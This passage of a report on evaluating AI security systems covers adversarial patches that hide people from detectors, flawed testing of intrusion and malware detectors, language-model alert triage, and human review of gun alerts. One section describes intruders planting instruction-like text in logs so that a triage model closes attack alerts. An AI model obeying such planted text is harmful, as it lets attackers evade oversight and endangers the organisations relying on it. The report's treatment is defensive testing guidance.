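The easiest ways to evade a camera require no knowledge of AI. A person can wear a mask, look down at a phone, keep a gun under a coat or use a door without a camera. In the New York subway trial, riders could reportedly decline the scan and walk to another turnstile. These methods work against many products, and a better model can't detect something the camera never captures.

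Testers can cheaply measure how evasion affects the detection rate. Volunteers walk a route normally, then walk it again after the testers have shown them the camera and offered £20 to anyone who gets through without an alert. As in a site trial, testers should calculate the detection rate from every walk, including those where volunteers take a side street to avoid the camera.

The buyer could set the system to flag every covered face, but on a cold day it would flag many people wearing scarves.

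### The 2019 printed patch

A more sophisticated way to evade cameras is to use an adversarial patch, a printed pattern designed to make a model fail. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) made the first such patch aimed at hiding people. It targeted YOLOv2, which detects people and other objects in a picture. An intruder alarm may depend on a similar detector. Face matching and gun detection need separate tests. Thys and colleagues cite earlier work in which printed glasses fooled face recognition.

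The patch was about 40 centimetres square. The researchers pasted several versions onto photographs of pedestrians and counted how many people the detector still found at a fixed threshold.

| Patch | Detection rate |
|---|---:|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.1% |
| Weakest designed pattern | 77.6% |
| Second designed pattern | 39.3% |
| Strongest designed pattern | 26.5% |

The first row is 100% by definition, because the researchers treated the detector's own results on the unaltered pictures as correct. The noise patch lowered detection by about 13 percentage points, which is the effect of covering part of the body with any pattern. The strongest design lowered it by another 61 points. A tester who tried only the weakest design would have reported that patches hide 22% of people, although the strongest hid 74%.

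There was much less evidence from real cameras. Thys and colleagues filmed people holding a printed patch and judged that it worked "quite well", but they gave no detection rate. The patch had to be in the right position on the body, and it did not work well against Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design.

### Newer detectors

In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) tested the 2019 patch on other detectors, again by pasting it onto photographs. The table shows average precision, which was 100 for every detector without a patch.

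| Detector | With random noise | With the 2019 patch | Extra loss from the design |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| YOLOv2 | 92 | 25 | 67 |
| YOLOv5, smallest version | 92 | 35 | 57 |
| YOLOv5, largest version | 88 | 81 | 8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 95 | 73 | 22 |
| DETR | 78 | 51 | 26 |

On the largest YOLOv5, the famous patch worked little better than noise. This resistance protects a buyer only from opponents who reuse an old patch. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, made new patches for each of 11 detectors. These patches cut average precision for detecting people to 65 for YOLOv7 and to less than 5 for a detector that uses a transformer, a newer type of model, so being newer did not in itself protect a detector.

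Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025) report in *Vision Transformers* that patches made four transformer models miss between 40% and almost 100% of people. The models only decided whether a picture contained a person, and each patch was resized to 30–60% of the picture. A patch that large could hide much of a person whatever its pattern, so a buyer would need the result for a plain patch of the same size.

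### Distance, angle and movement

Printing often weakens a patch. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), YOLOv3's average confidence in the objects it detected was 0.96 without a patch, 0.55 with a patch pasted into the picture, and 0.88 with the same patch printed.

In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) photographed printed patches on road signs, a laptop and other objects from many positions. They measured how often each patch fooled an image model in these photographs and compared that with the rate predicted by pasting the patch into pictures.

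| Distance and viewing angle | Success in photographs | Prediction from pasting |
|---|---:|---:|
| Under 1 m, within 15° of head-on | 63% | 50% |
| Under 1 m, 45° or more | 0.2% | 60% |
| 1–3 m, 45° or more | 67% | 56% |
| 3 m or more, within 15° of head-on | 25% | 14% |
| All photographs | 45% | 52% |

The two overall figures are close, but the prediction for steep angles at close range was wrong by 60 percentage points. Beyond three metres, pasting underestimated the danger. Yuan and Zhang's own method, which builds a 3D model of the scene from photographs, predicted the overall rate to within one point. It was less reliable beyond three metres, where many security cameras work. For head-on views at those distances, it predicted 42% when the actual rate was 25%.

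Patches worn by people also tend to work best at close range. Zheng and colleagues printed 30 patches and found that the detector's average precision rose from 60 to 85 as the distance increased to nine metres. The patches in *PapMOT* (2025), which target software that follows several people at once, worked only between 0.8 and 4.1 metres from the camera. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a camera in a car approached a person wearing a patch on A4 paper. A small detector, YOLOv4-tiny, missed the person for more than two seconds once the car was within four metres.

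A person who walks towards a camera from 20 metres away at 1.4 metres a second is more than four metres away for about 11 seconds and within four metres for about three. A patch that works only at close range would probably fail against a camera with a long view down a corridor. It might succeed against a camera mounted above a door, which covers only the last few metres, so testers should start with cameras like that.

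Evasion is even harder when people move. Bagley and colleagues compared patches under controlled conditions using life-sized cardboard cut-outs. The patches usually became less effective with distance, though erratically. When real people turned and moved, the patches failed in most cases. In the physical tests, the team also tried its patches on other detectors, but found the results "not good enough to be reported". If other teams leave out failures too, published studies make patches look more dangerous than they are.

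Patterned clothing may overcome some of these limits. In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) designed a pattern that covers whole garments, for people moving under high-mounted cameras. They report a 74.8% success rate against the YOLOv5 detector in physical tests. If that is the share of frames missed, the detector still found the person in about one frame in four, and whether those detections triggered an alert would depend on the system's alert rule.

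Simulation can help testers choose which designs to print. In *PADetBench*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) simulated 23 attacks and 48 detectors, far more combinations than a buyer could test by hand. But testers should print several designs, because the strongest one on a computer may not be the strongest at the site. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) found this with patches meant to hide vehicles from overhead cameras.

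### Why defences fail against someone who adapts

Some defences look for suspicious patterns and blank them out before the detector runs. Zheng and colleagues retrained one of these, Ad-YOLO, on a large collection of patches. It then brought average precision to between 71 and 79 on five kinds of patch from the collection, but only to 22 and 38 on two kinds it had not been trained on. Another defence, NAPGuard, did better, scoring 85 to 86 on the familiar kinds and 71 to 73 on the new ones. Testing with a fixed set of attacks mainly shows whether a defence can handle those attacks, and an opponent can use others.

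In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the finished defence works and designs the attack to get around it. For example, if a defence removes areas of busy pattern, the attacker can use a smoother pattern. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, such attacks defeated several defences. One called PAD remained fairly robust, but it took about 30 seconds per picture, or about five minutes for each second of video at ten frames a second. In the tests with printed patches, it also tended to mistake people for patches.

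A defence can also pass because the tester's search for attacks was too weak. Attack software usually makes small changes to a pattern and keeps those that lower the detector's score. Some defences disrupt this search without removing the model's weaknesses, so the tester finds no successful attack and wrongly concludes that none exists. According to Talluri, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes attacks that broke seven defences from a single conference.

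Developers' own adaptive tests have often been inadequate too. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, got past 13 published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. They found that no single strategy would have defeated all 13, and concluded that testers must tailor the attack to each defence by hand. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, tested defences that adjust themselves while running. They found that none was significantly better than a fixed defence, and that some weakened the underlying model.

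A buyer should give an independent team the finished product, a full description of its defences and a set number of weeks to defeat it. The team's report should list what it tried, because "no attack succeeded" means little if the team spent only an afternoon trying. If the supplier then changes the defence, the team has to attack the new version.

### What certified robustness guarantees

Certified robustness uses a mathematical proof instead of searching for attacks. For a given picture and a stated set of changes, the proof guarantees that the system will respond correctly to every change in the set, including those nobody has tried.

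*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, 2022) defends against patches that hide objects from a detector. The software covers different parts of the picture in turn, trying to cover the whole patch in at least one version, and runs an ordinary detector on the results. A separate procedure checks whether the software can guarantee detection of a particular object wherever the patch might be. An earlier system, *DetectorGuard* (2021), guarantees that it will either detect a certified object or raise an alert, so staff would also have to respond to those alerts.

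The guarantee covers only objects that pass the check. Suppose a system finds 930 of 1,000 people in test pictures without patches, and can certify 300 of them. Its detection rate on those pictures would be at least 30% against any patch within the stated limits. The proof says nothing about the other 700 people, or about a new picture from a darker camera. (These numbers are invented.)

The certificate also covers only a narrow range of changes. ObjectSeeker requires limits on the number and size of patches, and Zheng and colleagues report that the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of patches. Against one patch from one attack method, YOLOv3's average precision was 69 with ObjectSeeker and 87 with the best defence that had no certificate. The buyer may have to choose between better results against known attacks and lower but proven performance.

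A certificate for one small patch doesn't cover a fully patterned jacket, a hood or someone walking round the back of the building. Attackers can also exploit the certified limit on the size of changes. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack that made changes larger than this limit but still invisible to people, and obtained a false certificate for the altered picture.

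### How much the lack of known incidents shows

A buyer might object that few real cases of sophisticated evasion are on record. The research does little to settle this, since Talluri examined nine sources on testing AI models against attack and found no field studies of incidents in working systems.

The lack of known cases is stronger evidence for some crimes than for others. A burglar in a patterned jacket may avoid an alert but still appears on the video, which staff will probably watch after a theft. If such burglaries were common, somebody should have noticed the strange clothing by now. If a wanted man evades a police camera by wearing a cap, there is no alert to count and nobody has a reason to watch the video. If investigators discovered one in 50 such evasions, about 150 could have happened without a single known case, by the same 3/*n* rule that applies to tests with no false alerts.

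Every buyer should test hoods, masks and side doors, because anyone can use them at no cost. Buyers should also test printed patterns if intruders have a strong motive and might get hold of the detector, especially if the cameras film people only at close range. When staff learn of an intruder from something other than an alert, such as a broken lock, they should check whether the cameras recorded the person and find out why the system sent no alert.

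## Testing detectors of network intrusion and malicious software

People who attack computer networks also adapt to detectors, and they can change their methods far more than an intruder can change his appearance. Next year's malicious software may have little in common with this year's. A detector can therefore do very well on recorded attacks but badly on the ones its buyer will face, and several common testing mistakes hide this difference.

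### What the detectors learn from

Many intrusion detectors that use machine learning analyse flows. A flow summarises one exchange between two computers, with features such as its duration, its size and the gaps between packets, the small units in which networks carry data. The program CICFlowMeter calculates about 80 of these features, according to *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), a survey of test data. A malware detector for phones uses features of each app, such as the permissions it requests and the web addresses it contains. Developers can train either kind of detector on examples labelled harmless or malicious, or on ordinary activity alone so that it flags whatever differs.

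Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) that intrusion detection is hard for machine learning, which works best at finding more of what it has already seen, as when a shop recommends products similar to past purchases. Buyers of intrusion detectors often want to catch attacks unlike any in the training data. Normal traffic also varies so much that unusual activity is common and mostly harmless, so an analyst who is told only that something is unusual must still work out whether it matters. Their argument applies mainly to detectors trained on ordinary activity. A detector trained on known attacks has an easier task, as long as new attacks resemble old ones.

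Malware is harder to label than pictures are. Anyone can see a gun in a clear photograph, but establishing that a program is malicious can take an analyst days. Researchers often rely on VirusTotal, a service that runs each file through many antivirus scanners, and the scanners don't always agree. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) cites evidence that the verdicts become stable only after about a year, so labels are least reliable for the newest malware, which matters most to a buyer.

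### Duplicates and random splits

The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity published CIC-IDS2017, one of the most widely used test sets, which contains five days of network traffic that includes attacks. *Network Intrusion Datasets* lists errors that users found in the institute's data, including duplicated packets, inconsistent timestamps, wrong labels and incorrectly assembled flows. Researchers have since released corrected versions. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) cites work showing that such errors substantially changed detectors' reported performance.

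Two papers that both name CIC-IDS2017 as their dataset may not have tested on the same data. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) compared the number of flows of each type that different papers reported for the dataset and found that no two papers' counts matched. A buyer should ask which version the supplier used and what data the supplier removed from it.

Even clean data can give misleading results if testers split it at random. *Efficient Network Representation for GNN-based Intrusion Detection* (2023) points out that one attack in CIC-IDS2017 can appear as several closely related flows. Suppose an attack produces ten flows, and testers put a random 80% of all flows in the training set. Any flow from that attack in the test set then almost certainly has a related flow in the training set. With only two flows per attack, the chance is still 80%. Researchers call this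 data leakage, because information from the test reaches the model during training. Testers can prevent it by keeping all flows from an attack in the same set, just as testers of gun detectors should keep all frames from a robbery together.

Duplicates can leak in the same way. *Data Curation and Quality Assurance for Machine Learning-based Cyber Intrusion Detection* (2021) notes that repeated records within the training data may reflect how common an attack is, but a large overlap between training and test data can bias the result. Suppose 40% of the attacks in a test also appear in the training data, and the detector finds all of those and half of the others. Its reported detection rate would be 70%, although it finds only half of the attacks it hasn't seen.

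### Giveaway features and unrealistic proportions

Real attacks are hard to record, so researchers often stage them, and staged traffic can contain clues that make the attack unrealistically easy to detect. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, examined a two-hour recording in which Mirai, malware that takes over household devices, infects a small network. Harmless traffic seemed to stop when the attack began, and the number of packets changed sharply. They compared Kitsune, a detector built from several neural networks, with a simple rule that raised an alert whenever the number of packets in ten seconds fell outside the usual range. At a false alert rate of 0.1%, Kitsune detected 88.2% of the malicious packets and the rule detected 99.6%. The rule would probably miss a quieter infection on a busy network. Kitsune may be good at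 finding other attacks, but a test on this recording can't show that. A tester should always run a very simple rule alongside the product, because the test is too easy if the rule does as well.

When harmless and malicious examples come from different places, a detector can also tell them apart by signs of their source rather than signs of harm. Arp and colleagues trained two Android malware detectors on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app stores, then repeated the experiment with malware from Google Play.

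| Detector and measure | Malware from Chinese stores | Malware from Google Play |
|---|---:|---:|
| Drebin, accuracy | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Drebin, detection rate | 96.4% | 84.6% |
| Opseqs, accuracy | 97.2% | 94.8% |
| Opseqs, detection rate | 88.3% | 73.4% |

The web address of Google Play was one of the five features that most strongly marked an app as harmless, so the model had partly learned which app store an app came from. This problem barely showed in the accuracy score because ten in eleven apps were harmless.

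Test data with a larger share of attacks than the buyer's network also make a detector's precision look too high. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* uses test data with 40,000 harmless flows and more than 14,000 attacks, so at least 26% of the flows are attacks. On that mix, a detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false alert rate would have a precision of 97%. On the network Axelsson imagined, where 2 records in 100,000 come from attacks, its precision would be 0.2%. (These are this report's calculations.) Testers can still use an artificial mix to measure the detection rate and the false alert rate separately, but they have to calculate any figure that depends on precision from the proportions in the buyer's network.

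### How common the mistakes are

Arp and colleagues looked for ten such mistakes in 30 papers from leading security conferences. Two reviewers assessed each paper independently, and a third helped to settle disputes. The reviewers gave the papers the benefit of the doubt. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method for security research with large language models, the type of model behind chatbots.

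| | Arp and colleagues | Evertz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 30, from ten years | 72, from 2023 and 2024 |
| Mistakes on the list | 10 | 9 |
| Fewest in any paper | 3 | 1 |
| Most common, at least in part | Unrepresentative data (90%) | Model version not fully identified (86%) |
| Test data leaking into training | 73% | 65%, including likely cases |
| Share of mistakes that the papers discussed | 22% | 16% |

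The leakage row is only a rough comparison. Arp and colleagues counted any use of information that a detector would not have in practice, such as tuning it on the test data. Most of the cases in the newer review are likely rather than confirmed, because nobody outside the developer knows what text a commercial model was trained on. The two lists also differ, so the drop from three mistakes to one doesn't show that research has improved.

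Neither count measures how far the mistakes inflated the results. Arp and colleagues also surveyed the researchers who wrote the 30 papers. The 49 who replied agreed with 63% of the findings on average, but all accepted that their own paper might contain at least one of the mistakes. If peer-reviewed work at the best conferences has these mistakes, a buyer should expect them in a supplier's unpublished tests too.

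### Testing in time order

Pendlebury and colleagues showed how much difference a realistic test can make. They collected 129,728 Android apps dated from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, and set three rules:

1. Every app in the training data must be older than every app in the test data.
2. Harmless and malicious apps must come from the same period. Otherwise, a model can tell them apart by features that only reveal their age.
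3. The share of malware in the test must match the share that users meet, which various sources put at between 6% and 19% for Android.

They scored detectors by F1, which combines precision *p* and detection rate *d* into one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2*pd* / (*p* + *d*)

The table compares random splits with tests that followed the time rules, with detectors trained on data from 2014 and tested on data from 2015 and 2016. The author calculated the last column.

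| Split | Malware in training and test | Drebin | MaMaDroid | Calling every app malware |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | 90% | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Time order | 90% | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Random | 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| Time order | 10% | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.18 |

When a realistic share of the test apps were malware, training on older apps and testing on newer ones cut Drebin's score by more than a third and MaMaDroid's by more than half. When 90% of the test apps were malware, the scores hardly fell, but they didn't show that the detectors worked, because a program that called every app malicious would have scored 0.95, slightly more than Drebin.

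A single score for two years can hide a steady decline, so Pendlebury and colleagues plotted F1 for each month. They also summarised the plot as the area under it, called AUT (area under time). If *f*₁ to *f*ₙ are the scores in *n* successive months, then:

AUT = (1 / (*n* − 1)) × sum over *k* from 1 to *n* − 1 of (*f*ₖ + *f*ₖ₊₁) / 2

A detector that never made a mistake would have an AUT of 1. Over 24 months, a neural network scored 0.64, Drebin 0.58 and MaMaDroid 0.32. A buyer who relied on the best scores in the original papers would have ranked MaMaDroid first.

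The plot matters as well as the area, because detectors with the same AUT can perform differently over time. A detector whose score falls evenly from 0.9 to 0.3 has the same AUT as one that stays at 0.6. Drebin beat the neural network for the first few months, so a company that installs a newly trained version every quarter might reasonably prefer it, but one that updates every two years should not.

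Even these lower scores may overstate how well the detectors work. Pendlebury and colleagues left out apps that one to three antivirus scanners had flagged, about 13% of the collection they drew on, because the labels were doubtful. Doubtful apps are probably harder to classify, and a detector in use can't skip them. Arp and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on the Android study, later advised testers not to remove uncertain cases from test data. Testers should also train the detector with the labels that existed on the training date. If they use verdicts that settled a year later, the model learns from information that wasn't available on that date, even if the apps are in chronological order.

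### Newer results on drift and on other networks

These figures describe apps and detectors that are now about ten years old. More recent collections cover longer periods, and detectors' performance still falls. *LAMDA* (2025) contains more than a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, and standard machine learning models tested on it perform worse over time. *McNdroid* (2026), which spans 12 years, reports that methods designed to adapt to long-term changes in malware also have difficulty with them. About 37% of the apps in LAMDA are malicious, roughly twice the highest estimate of malware's share of Android apps that Pendlebury and colleagues found. Testers who use LAMDA therefore need to remove some of the malware from the test set before they calculate precision or F1.

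*TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the earlier Android study, found that detectors may remain inconsistent over time even with regular retraining. Late labels are one possible reason, since a model can't learn from an attack that nobody has yet identified.

To measure drift without waiting a year, a buyer can ask the supplier to run the version it sold a year ago on malware discovered since then and plot the results by month. If the supplier releases monthly updates, it can test each version on the following month's files, which is closer to what customers experience.

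Moving a detector to another network can reduce its performance as much as the passage of time does. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) trained models on one of two public datasets and tested them on the other. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was the best model when trained and tested on the same dataset, but its performance dropped sharply when it was tested on the other, whichever dataset it was trained on. The datasets shared only seven features, so the models also had less information to work with. Testers could separate the effect of changing networks from the effect of having fewer features by testing a seven-feature model on data from its own network.

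Other studies have also found large drops in performance. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) describes one in which four models were nearly perfect on one company-network dataset and no better than chance on three others. In another, on industrial devices, the average F1 across classes of traffic fell by up to 30 percentage points. The paper also cites Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti, who found that combining datasets can widen the range of attacks a detector covers without extra labelling.

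Because none of these datasets comes from the buyer's network, the buyer should run the detector on its own traffic for several weeks to count false alerts. It should also have a security team carry out harmless simulated attacks and log the time of each. The simulated attacks serve the same purpose as the known volunteers in a face matching trial. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that AI systems are rapidly getting better at carrying out attacks on their own, so a test set recorded in 2017 may be a poor guide to the attacks a buyer will face now.

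A test that simulates evasion by changing a flow's features needs to check that the altered flow could occur in real traffic. For example, the average packet size multiplied by the number of packets must equal the total size. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* allowed changes only to features an attacker could control, counted how often the changes broke such rules, and repeated the experiment with the rules enforced.

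### Language models that sort alerts

Large organisations send alerts from many detectors to a security operations centre. Analysts there triage each alert, either closing it or passing it on for deeper investigation. *CORTEX* (2025) cites research that puts the share of false alerts at about 99% and industry reports that put it at 40–45%. Part of the gap between these estimates may come from alerts that correctly identify a suspicious pattern in legitimate activity, such as an administrator scanning the company's own network.

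Developers now offer language models to do some of this work, but many benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) cover only part of it. CyberSOCEval tests malware analysis and reasoning about threat reports, and ExCyTIn-Bench tests whether a model can answer questions by searching security logs. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 25 investigations and 135 alerts. Newer models did much better than older ones but still had plenty of room for improvement. Each alert came with a selected recording of network traffic, so the test didn't measure whether models could find the right evidence themselves.

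Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, built a test called ALERT-BENCH to measure that. They replayed four days of recorded activity from a simulated company, including a multi-stage attack. The model received one alert at a time and had to search the surrounding records before closing the alert or passing it on. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 belonged to the attack.

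The team tried five common ways of organising a model's work, such as having it review its own answer. They missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. When a search returned no records, four of the five closed at least 88% of the attack alerts, although an empty result may only mean that the model searched in the wrong place. Self-review made the results worse, with one method correcting 16 wrong decisions but reversing 79 correct ones, probably because the model reread the same evidence without looking for more.

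The team then designed AIDA, a system in which one part of the software proposes a decision, another challenges it and a third judges between them. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and passed 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. The improvement is large, but the team designed AIDA after studying failures on the same 1,247 alerts, so its design may suit those alerts better than others.

Two rules about failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A program that passed on every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would have found 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA (author's calculation). That program would be useless on a network where broken links cause the same errors. The other five attack alerts include the only two about an intruder gaining higher privileges, arguably the most serious stage of the attack.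 The seven attack alerts AIDA missed could have included both, so its overall detection rate doesn't show how well it handles that stage.

The share of attacks in this test, 18%, is also far higher than most centres would see. AIDA's published scores imply that it passed on about 1.2% of the harmless alerts. If a centre received 10,000 alerts a day and ten were part of an attack, a system with those rates would send analysts about 127 alerts, of which about 8% would be part of an attack (author's calculation). That would still save a great deal of work, provided the miss rate was no higher on other attacks.

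Another risk of public test material is that a language model may have read the answers during training. In an experiment on finding flaws in program code, Evertz and colleagues added a fifth of the test data to the training data, and F1 rose by 0.08 to 0.11. They then asked commercial and open models to complete text from a well-known public test set, and none could reproduce any of it. That is reassuring about that test set, but a model may benefit from text it can't reproduce. Jajodia and colleagues took their investigations from training websites with published solutions, so they reworded the descriptions, removed names and also tried tasks published after the models' training had ended. A buyer can go further by testing with alerts from its own closed cases, which have never been public.

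### Repeated runs and changing versions

A language model can give different answers to the same alert, so one run is not enough to test it. Suppose two models each find 60 of 100 attacks in one run. The first finds the same 60 every time, while the second has a 60% chance of finding each attack on any run. A majority vote over five runs would leave the first model at 60% and raise the second to about 68%. Testers can tell the two apart by running each model several times on every alert and reporting how many decisions change. One of the five methods in ALERT-BENCH used majority voting and still missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts, which suggests that many of its mistakes were consistent.

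Updates can change the results far more. Evertz and colleagues gave the same posts to two versions of GPT-4 and asked which were hateful. One version found 82% of the hateful posts and the other 41%, though the second was more often right when it flagged a post. The models are old and the task was different, but a company that buys alert triage through an online service faces the same problem. The contract should name the exact version, and the supplier should give notice before changing it so that the buyer can repeat the test first.

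### Instructions hidden in the data

Language models also have trouble distinguishing commands from data, as Evertz and colleagues note. This matters for triage because an intruder can write some of the text the model reads, such as a file name or an email. If that text resembles an instruction to treat the activity as harmless, the model may follow it and close the alert. A model that searches the logs itself can come across such text even when the original alert contains none.

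To test for this, the buyer's security team can prepare pairs of attack alerts that differ only in whether the records contain text written to influence the model. If the model closes more alerts when the text is present, the difference shows how far an outsider can sway it. As with attempts to evade cameras, the team should try many wordings and report the success rate of the most effective one as well as the average. A model that passes may still be swayed by a wording the team didn't try, so the buyer should also limit what the model can do. For example, ordinary software can send alerts about the most important computers to a person regardless of the model's output, and a model that only sorts alerts doesn't need permission to delete records or switch off defences.

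## Testing the people who check the alerts

Suppliers and police forces often answer worries about false alerts by saying that a person checks each one. These reviewers accept some false alerts and reject some correct ones, so a buyer can test them in much the same way as the software.

### Review as a second detector

Let *a* be the share of correct alerts that reviewers accept, and *c* the share of false alerts that they accept. If the software has a detection rate *d* and a false alert rate *f*, then:

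joint detection rate = *d* × *a*

joint false alert rate = *f* × *c*

The school district with 7,000 cameras gets 7,000 false alerts a year, one per camera. If reviewers accept 4% of false alerts and 95% of correct ones, the police receive 280 false alerts a year instead. The software detects 90% of guns, so if one real gun a year comes into view, about one in 330 of the alerts that reach the police is correct, compared with one in 7,800 before review. But review also lowers the detection rate from 90%, the minimum the district required, to 85.5%. Review cannot raise the detection rate, because reviewers are never alerted to guns that the software misses, like the one at Antioch.

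The 4% in this example is close to a real figure. Maryland's education inspector found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged in Baltimore County, according to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), a Newsweek article produced with an AI assistant. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the schools required a call to the police. So of every 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 reached the schools and fewer than four required a call to the police.

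Some of the other 396 were replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so the monitors were not necessarily wrong about them. The inspector's published figures can't be used to estimate *a*, because they don't include real guns that the monitors dismissed. A team that dismissed alerts too readily could also filter out 96% of them.

Adding a second reviewer helps only if the two people make mistakes on different pictures. If each accepts 4% of false alerts, 0.16% get past both when their mistakes are independent, but 4% do when both make the same mistakes. The second reviewer also takes time and may reject an alert about a real gun.

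### Why a reviewer's general error rate misleads

Measuring *c* with a random set of harmless pictures will give a result that is far too low, because the harmless pictures the software passes on to reviewers are the ones that look most like targets.

Suppose a reviewer looks at 10,000 harmless clips. In 9,900 of them nothing resembles a gun, and the reviewer wrongly reports a gun in ten. The other 100 contain look-alikes, and the reviewer is wrong about 30. The general error rate is 40 in 10,000, or 0.4%. Now suppose the software flags 50 of the look-alikes and nothing else. Someone who multiplied 50 by 0.4% would expect 0.2 false alerts to survive review, but the reviewer accepts 30% of look-alikes, so about 15 survive. (All these numbers are invented.)

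Experiments on faces suggest that the effect is real. In 2014, the psychologist David White and colleagues asked Australian passport officers to compare people standing in front of them with photographs. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. A year later, White and another team tested people on the candidates that search software had picked from a large passport database. Participants made errors on more than half of the searches for adults, and passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students. Specially trained examiners did about 20 percentage points better. Checking a list is harder than checking one photograph for other reasons too, so resemblance may not explain the whole increase in errors. Still, an ordinary face-matching test doesn't measure how accurately a police force's staff check the candidates that software picks.

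### Kenwood High School

The Doritos alert passed one human check and failed the next. A company spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner that Omnilert's monitoring team looked at the image and forwarded it because it "closely resembled a gun being held". The inspector later concluded that the position and angle of the student's hand, not the bag alone, had triggered the alert. The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), except the dispatch time, which IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* takes from the students' complaint.

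| 20 October 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.04 pm | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7.05–7.06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police representative review and cancel it |
| 7.17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7.21 pm | The police dispatch officers |
| 7.23 pm | The first officer arrives |

The process failed at the cancellation. Fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened it from a text message, paused the video and enlarged the image. The inspector found that zooming in like that on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation message, The Baltimore Banner reports. The principal told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds. The students' lawyer says the principal overrode it, which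 would be a different fault. No court has yet decided between the two accounts.

The rules were unclear even to the district. Its spokesperson first said the principal had followed protocol, then said administrators were expected to work with the central security staff. The district also says it sends alerts to principals only "for awareness purposes", but a principal who sees a picture of an apparent gunman will probably want to act.

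The police also had chances to stop the response. According to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, the lawsuit alleges the responding officers had the picture but did not review it before drawing their guns. Omnilert has since apologised to the students and said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

Rare lapses like this add up. The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that the county gets 12 false positives a day. If all 12 reach the schools and staff cancel them, staff cancel about 4,400 alerts a year. If somebody called the police anyway for just one in 4,400, the county would have about one needless armed response a year.

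Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same software but sends alerts only to its security team. Its security director said the district had not had any false positives, which is hard to interpret without knowing what he counts as a false positive. But principals there don't receive the alerts, so they can't forward them. The inspector recommended that Baltimore County review how many people receive alerts, have everyone view them in the same app, and train executive staff and police twice a year.

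### The clarinet and the shadow

On 9 December 2025, ZeroEyes's AI flagged a student's clarinet as a gun at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, and the company's staff confirmed the alert. The school went into lockdown, and an officer searched the classrooms. Dispatchers then told him that, on a closer look at the image, the rifle might be a band instrument, according to The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025). He found the student in the band room, where pupils were hiding.

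The supplier's review failed, though ZeroEyes disputes this. "We don't think we made an error, nor does the school," its co-founder Sam Alaimo said. The police report partly supports him. The student wore camouflage and a tactical vest for a dress-up day and held the clarinet like a shouldered rifle, according to News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025). The superintendent also said the system had worked as intended. Alaimo added that school and police leaders want an alert if there is "a fraction of a doubt".

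That is a reasonable policy for a school, but it means running the review at a very low threshold, so the buyer should expect a high *c*. A supplier can't fairly present the same reviewers as a strong filter against false alerts. The clarinet also counts as a false alert under any policy, because there was no gun. Somebody identified the instrument from the cameras while the officer was still searching, so a reviewer with more time could have done the same.

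In October 2023, ZeroEyes staff had made a similar decision at Brazoswood High School in Texas, where the shadow on the ditch looked like a rifle and the position of a student's arm added to the resemblance. An executive told KPRC 2 that the company's analysts "erred on the side of safety" and judged the shape to be a rifle (*Brazoswood High School false active shooter lockdown prompts concerns*, 2023). Here too the supplier's review failed, and school officials relied on it when they ordered the lockdown. A few seconds of video would probably have settled the matter, because the shadow would have stayed in place when the student walked on.

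These cases can't show how often reviewers fail, because alerts that reviewers reject rarely make the news. Brazoswood's district said that in the preceding months, ZeroEyes staff had dismissed other suspicious images before anyone at the school saw them.

### Wrongful arrests after face searches

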